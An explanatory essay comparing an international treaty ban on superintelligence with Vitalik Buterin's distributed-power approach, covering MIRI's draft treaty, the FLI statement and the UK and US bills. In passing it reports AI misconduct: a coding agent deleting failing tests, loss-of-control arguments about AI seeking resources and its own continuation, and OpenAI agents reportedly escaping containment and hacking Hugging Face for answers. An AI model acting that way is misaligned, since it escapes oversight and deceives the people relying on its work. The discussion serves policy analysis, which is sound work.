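# Treaty bans versus distributed power: the assumptions behind two strategies for reducing superintelligence risk

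## Superintelligence, its dangers and the two strategies

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies are trying to, and many researchers think the attempt could end in human extinction. People who take that danger seriously disagree about how to reduce it. Some want governments to ban superintelligence by international treaty. Others want capable AI, and the means of defence against it, spread so widely that no person, company, state or machine can dominate the rest. In their pure forms the two strategies conflict, because a ban needs someone with the power to stop a project anywhere in the world, and the second strategy aims to prevent anyone from having that much power.

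### Terms

The board game Go illustrates what "far exceeds" means. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues recount in *The Problem* (2025) that, within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A superintelligence would have that kind of edge in science, business and war as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice. They distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people and might lead to superintelligence quickly or slowly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates recent progress by comparing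 the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. A superintelligence would need to be that brilliant in nearly every field.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to get rid of the errors from some failing tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The errors are gone but the program is still broken, which is a small failure of alignment. Engineers cannot simply look inside an AI system and correct its aim, because they grow these systems from huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, as Miotti explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside them.

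Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. The data centres that hold it can draw as much power as a small city, which makes them hard to hide. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. If a new training technique halves the compute a model needs, a developer with half the chips can build it. Miotti thinks better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, put superintelligence within reach of projects too small to monitor.

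An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Publication is irreversible because no company can disable copies already on thousands of private machines. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos in 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them.

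### Four dangers

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The best-known argument for expecting it is in *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. *The Problem* argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal. The system would not have to hate anyone. More resources and continued operation help with almost any objective, so it may pursue them even if nobody asked it to.

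*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that seeking resources could help a system reach its goals but denies that every capable AI must therefore seek power. It also separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, with no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and evidence of serious harm is not enough to show that. Estimates of the danger are uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has given a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and has also put the existential threat above 50%.

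Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry about control as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\mathrm{AI}}(t) - C_{\mathrm{control}}(t),$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a widening gap need not mean disaster if the safeguards began with a good margin. The formula is still a handy way to place the two strategies. A ban tries to hold the first term down while the second catches up. Advocates of distributed power mostly try to raise the second, and to keep any one group from owning it.

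Deliberate misuse requires no failure of alignment, because the system is doing what a malicious user wants. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could help states or non-state groups invent new biological weapons. AI can already carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release in April 2026 because of this capability, and Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency confirming that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

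Concentration of power means a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. The group might be a government, a company or an alliance of the two, and this could happen with an AI that is perfectly aligned with the group's wishes. Buterin sees this danger even in companies that hope to win the AI race for safety's sake. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he thinks advanced AI could end up under a narrow coalition of corporate leaders, policymakers and national authorities, and most people outside the winning country would have no legally binding claim on the gains.

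War between rivals could come before anyone has a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to it. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that feels it is falling behind might let a machine make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments can each believe they would win. The most dangerous route may be the fear of a sudden shift in power. If a rival's AI might soon find all of a state's hidden submarines and mobile launchers, that state may think it prudent to strike early. Some analysts doubt that this threat is real. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find these weapons. But a government that merely believed in the threat could still be quick to attack.

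Measures that reduce one danger can increase another. Restricting a powerful model to a few people makes it harder for terrorists to misuse, but gives those few more power. Publishing the weights spreads that power but makes misuse easier. A country that races ahead to avoid domination by a rival raises the chance of war and, if it cuts corners on safety, of losing control of the AI. People who agree on all four dangers can therefore still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about which dangers are most likely and which people could recover from.

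### The two strategies and their supporters

Supporters of a treaty ban want states to prohibit developing superintelligence at home, agree on the same ban internationally, check one another's compliance, and act against anyone who tries to build it anyway. Three organisations are prominent supporters. MIRI, whose researchers have drafted treaty text, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence using methods similar to today's. ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded, argues that no technical method for controlling superintelligence is in sight and that governments should act while they can still detect projects by their large data centres. Miotti would enforce the ban with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked on extreme risks since 2014, has assembled the widest coalition.

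The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI published it on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen.

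The Statement is short enough to be read in different ways. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The two texts also define superintelligence differently. In the Statement, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and in the announcement on "most" of them. A machine that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but could not run a company might meet only the looser definition, so the drafters of a treaty would have to choose between them.

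FLI also commissioned a US poll. The result relevant to the Statement is that 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but that does not follow, because someone can want regulation and also want their own country to develop it first.

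Supporters of a distributed-power strategy want AI capability, defensive technology and decision-making spread among many separate holders, so that others can always resist an attacker, a rogue system or a would-be ruler. Buterin's version is d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive and decentralised technology ahead of dangerous technology. It grew out of his essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), in which he argued that the direction of technical progress matters as much as its speed. Advocates of open-weight models share much of this outlook, and in 2026 a group of them issued an open letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length in *AI #179 Part 2*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also prefer resilience to restricting who may have AI.

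Members of this second camp hold their position for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. On that view, sharing the technology is ordinary good policy. Others think superintelligence may come soon and fear a monopoly on it more than they fear its spread. Buterin is undecided. He describes one school that expects a revolution on the scale of industrialisation and another that thinks world-destroying AI may be less than three years away, and he claims only "medium confidence" about any of it. Strong evidence that superintelligence was close would therefore remove Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for their position, but it might further convince those who mainly fear a monopoly.

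Other strategies include racing to lead and then using the lead to do alignment research, which Alexander (2026) defends in *Against SURA* as a fallback if a global pause fails. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### Cruxes, and the case of Buterin and FLI

A crux is a belief or value that, if it alone changed, would change which strategy a person supports. Many hotly debated points are not cruxes. Someone who supports the FLI Statement exactly as written would still support the prohibition after becoming convinced that scientists have learned to control superintelligence, because the second condition for lifting it, public buy-in, would not be met. For someone whose only reason for a ban is MIRI's argument about wrong goals, the same change of mind would remove that reason.

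Changing one belief while holding everything else fixed is somewhat artificial. Anyone who moves their forecast for superintelligence from thirty years to three will also think there is less time to build defences or negotiate a treaty. Some beliefs also matter only in pairs. For example, becoming convinced that a ban would work may change nothing for someone who doesn't yet think the danger is real. The test still helps show which disagreements are worth trying to resolve.

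Buterin's break with FLI is a good test case because he had funded much of FLI's work. In 2021 the creators of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a large amount of it as a marketing stunt. He gave part of it to FLI because of its plan to reduce risks from AI, biology and nuclear weapons. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he expected FLI to raise $10–25 million from the tokens, but it raised about $500 million. On 13 March 2026 he published a statement distancing himself from what FLI had since become.

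Buterin did not dispute that AI could threaten human survival, but he objected to large-scale political campaigning backed by big pools of money, which he thought could produce solutions "both authoritarian and fragile". In biosafety, he wrote, FLI's main approach was to put guards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests, but people can get around such guards. He feared that once the guards failed, the next steps would be a ban on open-source AI and then support for one "good-guy" company's global dominance, and that policies like these "make the rest of the world your enemy". According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026), he added that technology rules often exempt national-security organisations, which can themselves be the source of the risk. He had recently put about $40 million into defensive technology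 instead, much of it secure hardware.

FLI's public case for the prohibition, made months earlier, answers part of this criticism. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, directed the complaint about unaccountable power at the AI companies, saying that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The demand for public buy-in reflects the same concern. FLI also says that it wants controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education, which is quite different from wanting one company to dominate. None of this answers Buterin's point about exemptions, because a public can consent to a rule that its own security agencies then ignore. The two sides do agree on some points. Buterin praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supports and which warns against concentration of power, and he welcomed FLI's research on how to avoid such concentration.

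Buterin seems to object much more to exemptions from a restriction than to the restriction itself. If he came to believe that the safeguards in models and synthesis machines were unbreakable, and changed his mind about nothing else, he would no longer object that they are fragile. He would probably still oppose them, because he would expect the powerful to be exempt. He seems more open to a restriction that binds everyone equally. In January 2025 he floated an emergency measure, harsher than many regulators would contemplate, that would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Bitcoinist reported that part of its appeal for him was that nobody could authorise one device to keep running without authorising all the others.

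In July 2026 he said he remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, and proposed that people agree in advance on indicators of serious danger, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios*, 2026). Agreeing on indicators would let people with opposite forecasts support the same plan today. But the plan works only if the warning comes early enough to act on, and someone who expects AI to go from manageable to unstoppable in a few months has little reason to count on that.

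## What a treaty ban would prohibit and how it would run

Warning signs of the kind Buterin proposes would help only if governments knew what to do when they appeared. MIRI's researchers offer one answer, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that governments lack the political will for this and describe their numbers as guesses. The draft is still far more specific than FLI's one-sentence Statement, and it shows how much else states would have to control to prevent superintelligence.

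### Limits on training, chips and research

Under Article I, each member state promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from building it. It must also support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty from doing so. Nobody knows how close to superintelligence a developer can safely get, so the promise also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it.

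The central rule limits how much arithmetic goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The rule limits operations instead because a developer can estimate their number in advance.

| Operations used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
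|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using these models. No treaty could recall the open-weight ones, so the draft restricts only how much further people can train them. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions to the limits for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

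A limit on training is hard to enforce if developers can hide their chips, so Article V covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move every larger cluster into facilities open to inspectors. They would also have to update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

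The number 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, so they would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone could legally keep a cluster that small at home, but it would be too slow for a large illegal run. Other articles put chip factories under supervision and require facilities to show inspectors what their chips are doing.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken all of these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run at the legal limit would achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations today. Only about 30 models had passed $10^{25}$ by 2025. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to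 monitor those.

Article VIII therefore restricts research, which the drafters concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across many scattered computers. Some of this work would need the technical body's review, and the treaty would prohibit the rest. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, which would make the restrictions easier to enforce.

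This article probably conflicts most directly with the distributed-power strategy. A technique that lets a thousand small organisations pool their chips would reduce the power of the companies with the largest data centres. It would also let a developer evade the treaty's chip controls, so the draft restricts it.

### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they could vote only if it admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power over AI already lies. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint to a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director-general could act alone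 to change the training limits for up to 30 days.

A state under suspicion would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could restrict trade, seize assets, refuse visas or go to the UN Security Council. If all that failed, or in an emergency, they could carry out a targeted cyber or military attack on the project. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

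These procedures look much stronger against a small country than against either founder, the United States or China. The council needs consensus for its decisions, including approval of short-notice inspections, so either founder could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its own threats. The drafters seem to expect this, since the treaty text commits both countries to running independent verification in parallel.

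A state could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the other states made sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. Leaders could add conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to concentration of power. Even then, Scher and colleagues envisage one globally monitored development project, whereas Buterin wants many separate holders.

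### One training run under the treaty

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a new model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the same amount as R1. On 2,000 H100s, which cost about $60 million at 2025 prices, training would take a little over three weeks at full speed. The treaty prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, so the company's government must refuse permission unless the technical body grants an exception.

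If the company goes ahead in a hidden data centre, it also breaks the rule on chip clusters. Article II presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the company was trying to build. Another member can demand an explanation, and the government has five days to give one. If the government shuts the project down, the consequences may be limited to closer monitoring and the loss of some chips. If it protects the project, it faces sanctions and, in the extreme case, an attack. Under the treaty's text, a run no larger than R1's could set off this sequence. The proportionality requirement should prevent an attack over a run that small, but the council would judge proportionality only by consensus.

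If the company cuts the run to $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, it must send the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use, and it may use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it has concerns. The company may not spend the same number of operations on improving R1 itself, because the limit for existing models is $10^{23}$.

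The treatment of existing models is the most outdated part of the draft. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their rules would be enough if governments adopted them immediately. They also warned that once an AI could do a substantial part of AI research by itself, a treaty would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. AI may already have reached that point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A treaty signed today would therefore probably have to restrict the use of the strongest existing models, which the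 drafters had hoped to avoid because it requires more intrusive inspection.

### The British and American bills

Two groups of legislators proposed national bans in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer and describes it, in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, as a first step towards an international agreement.

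ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it is able to defeat, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Developing such a system, intentionally or recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would order the destruction of the model.

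Most of the bill concerns what comes before superintelligence. It would require suppliers of compute to keep records of their customers. It lists four dangerous skills, each exercised without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology. Deliberately making a model materially better at any of these, or trying to automate AI research, would count as helping to develop superintelligence. The bill would also bind the Crown, meaning the British state, so it lacks the exemption for national-security agencies that Buterin expects technology laws to include. But the home secretary would be in charge of enforcing it.

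The bill has little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual members very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government refused and that the bill's second reading, the first full debate, is set for 13 November. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers are exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

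The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it after a summer of alarming incidents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a pause on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

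The sponsors' definition seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI too. The version described on 23 September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) covers only systems that exceed human cognitive ability or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

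Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, asked for a more measured approach. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

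### The problem of definition

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The British and American definitions also depend, at least partly, on what a system could do to people who resisted it. Nobody can safely test whether a system has such abilities, and a regulator who waited for proof would act too late. All three texts therefore restrict precursors, which are things developers need to build superintelligence or abilities that models gain before reaching it.

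MIRI relies mainly on compute, the number of operations used in training, which inspectors can count before a model exists. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a model that predicts the weather and one that writes computer viruses could take the same number of operations to train. The right limit also changes whenever training methods improve. The two bills rely more on capabilities, which are closer to what people fear. However, developers usually discover capabilities only after training, and courts would have to decide what the bills' terms for them mean. For example, the American bill lists the capacity to deceive humans as one of its precursors, and almost any chatbot has that capacity to some degree.

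Reason objects that the American bill would make today's AI illegal. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six listed traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, the leading companies already have systems that the bill would ban. The penalties would also apply to people who break the law recklessly, without intending to.

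Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause a specialised program that reads X-rays, but it could affect a hospital that uses one of the strongest general models, since such a model may have a prohibited trait even if the hospital never uses that trait. The British bill has a similar difficulty with computer security. Training a model to find holes in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them is likely to make the model better at breaking into banks. ControlAI's draft requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary must explain to Parliament why they go no further than necessary, but the draft also rules out good intentions as a defence.

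Scher and colleagues answer more convincingly by accepting that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI. They set the limits low on purpose, because a limit that is too strict delays useful products, whereas one that is too loose could, in their view, kill everyone. Most current uses of AI could continue, since the draft leaves existing models in use. How convincing this is depends on how far today's systems are from dangerous ones. Someone who expects slow, visible progress towards dangerous systems can reasonably ask for a higher limit, with time to lower it later. But anyone who thinks AI could soon do AI research on its own has to set the limit at or below the current frontier, which will prohibit useful systems however carefully the treaty is worded.

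### What the time is for

A ban would give people more time to prepare for superintelligence, but it would not make superintelligence safe. MIRI wants people to use that time mainly for alignment research. It also wants governments to get better at working together and to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public campaign, have also argued for enhancing human intelligence so that smarter researchers can work on the alignment problem.

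Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, so they want a treaty that could last for decades and that leaders could end early. The length strongly affects how a ban compares with distributed power. If researchers needed only a few years to solve alignment, a short pause would bring most of the benefit, and the world would spend much less time under the treaty's research controls and two-member council. Leaders might still want a longer pause to deal with unemployment and concentration of power, which solving alignment would not fix.

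A ban that covers only some countries would delay superintelligence much less than a global one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The British bill would not cover work that a company does wholly abroad, so a developer could move its research and data centres to another country and continue there. Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international agreement.

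## How spreading power is meant to reduce the risk

Spreading power can begin without an international agreement. For example, a company can publish a model's weights, or a donor can pay for an open-source vaccine. But "power" here covers at least four things: access to AI models, ownership of compute, defensive technology and a say in political decisions. Spreading one can leave the others as concentrated as before.

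### What can be spread

Wider access to models mainly addresses concentration of power. If a government can cut foreigners off from the best models, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic's in 2026, everyone abroad depends on its goodwill. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this dependence, even if that model is some months behind the best. EconoTimes reports that Buterin also expects public weights to shrink the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people defensive tools. A small software firm could use such a model to find security holes in its code before a criminal did. But the criminal can download the same model, so wider access reduces misuse only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It does little about loss of control, because every organisation that receives a dangerously flawed model also receives the flaw.

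A published model is of little use to people without the chips to run it, and training a new one takes far more. According to the crypto-news article *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of this capacity is in huge clusters run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If more organisations and countries owned such clusters, a developer turned away by one owner could go to another, and no single company or government could switch off everyone's AI. This would also make power less concentrated, and it might make war less likely, since a country with its own data centres has less reason to fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. Networks such as Akash and Bittensor already let scattered owners rent out their chips or train models together, but they still depend on the handful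 of companies that make the chips.

Defensive technology can help even people who have no AI. Better air filters slow an engineered virus whether a terrorist or a rogue AI released it, and secure software is harder for either to break into. If attacks take more effort and succeed less often, misuse does less damage, and an AI that escapes control has fewer ways to seize power. Defence may also reduce the risk of war, because a government that expects to survive a first strike is under less pressure to strike first. But some military defences could increase that risk. A missile shield good enough to stop retaliation would make it safer for its owner to attack. Buterin is wary of military technology partly because someone who develops it with Ukraine in mind cannot know which war it will be used in next.

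Spreading political decisions means that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use AI in certain dangerous ways. A president who wanted to turn automated police against the opposition might, for example, need a court and the legislature to authorise it. This is the most direct check on concentration of power. If rival states share the decisions, each also learns something about what the others are doing, which could make a panicked attack less likely. The main drawback is that decisions take longer. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* warns that blockchain votes, which some enthusiasts want to use for such decisions, can take weeks just to reach a quorum. These votes are also usually allocated by tokens held instead of one per person, so a rich AI company could buy the votes that were supposed to restrain it.

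### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's programme focuses mainly on defence. The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, which means speeding up some technologies more than others. In 2023 Buterin sorted defence into four kinds. Macro physical defence protects people from armies and other causes of large-scale destruction, and micro physical defence protects them from disease. Cyber defence protects computers. Information defence helps people recognise falsehood and manipulation, for example through Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin matches the last three kinds to the ways an AI might take over. It could release a plague, hack the world's computers, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another.

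Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus within days, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Open-source instructions for a vaccine, which any modern hospital could make, are due within weeks. Most people rely on the filters and ventilation already in their buildings. About 60% follow a basic protocol, wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying home if they are infected. That is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak dies away in two months without anyone ordering a lockdown. The numbers are invented, and an attacker who knew about the filters and testers might design a pathogen to get around them. But the example shows what Buterin means by decentralised defence, which doesn't depend on one authority making the right decision in time.

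Buterin also thinks that easy defence protects freedom. Where people can easily defend themselves, a small community can refuse a ruler it dislikes. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many peoples long lived beyond the reach of states. Where attack is easier, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves need a protector, who can then demand obedience. So a technology that makes attacks harder should reduce both misuse and concentration of power. But this depends on who holds the defences. Buterin explicitly contrasts d/acc with the castles of medieval feudalism, which protected lords from peasants.

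This is why Buterin rejects central control even when its purpose is safety. He argues that the centre is often the source of the danger, citing Covid as an example. Government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Neither case proves that scattered decision-makers would have done better. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, and independent laboratories could also have accidents. But the slow acknowledgement does show the danger of depending on one authority for information. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) uses the term "sanctuary technology" for what he wants instead, which is systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

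Markets will not pay for enough of this, in his view, because a company cannot easily profit from something it gives away. He would fund open-source vaccines, air-quality equipment, cheap medical imaging, secure hardware and brain-computer interfaces. He also wants to spread the decisions about what to fund. One method he has worked on is quadratic funding, in which a pool of money tops up small donations so that a project receives

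$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the amount that person *i* gives. If 100 people give a project $1 each, it receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the project receives only $100. (Real pools are limited, so their organisers usually scale the payments down.) The formula rewards broad support over rich supporters, but it can become a popularity contest, and useful software that few people have heard of gets nothing. Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors to make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then extend those judgements to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors count most.

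### *Balance of Power* and the advantages of size

Good defences may not keep power spread out if the largest organisations grow faster than everyone else. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin worries about economies of scale, which let an organisation with twice the resources achieve more than twice as much. If a company is twice as big as its rival and both grow by 20% a year, it is still twice as big after ten years. If its size lets it grow by 30% a year while the rival still grows by 20%, it ends up about four and a half times as big. AI could widen such gaps much more. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that faster-than-exponential growth or a sudden jump could let the leader take over.

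He argues that large organisations used to be clumsy, and what they knew leaked out. Their departments quarrelled and their orders travelled slowly. Workers took their skills to competitors, who could also buy a product and take it apart to see how it worked. Automation now lets a few people run an enormous operation, so size is less of a handicap. Much modern technology also lets people use a product without giving them any control over it. Someone who bought a mechanical loom could open it up and copy it, but someone who uses a chatbot through a website sees only its answers.

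Buterin's main remedy is to force technology to spread. Some rules already do this, though legislators usually passed them for other reasons. The European Union requires phones to use the same USB-C charging port, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to lock customers in. Bans on non-compete clauses let engineers take what they know to a new employer. Buterin suggests going further by taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on a company that shares its technology. He also favours what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a company's service without its permission. For example, an independent app for reading a social network lets users escape the company's choices about what to show them while staying connected to their friends there.

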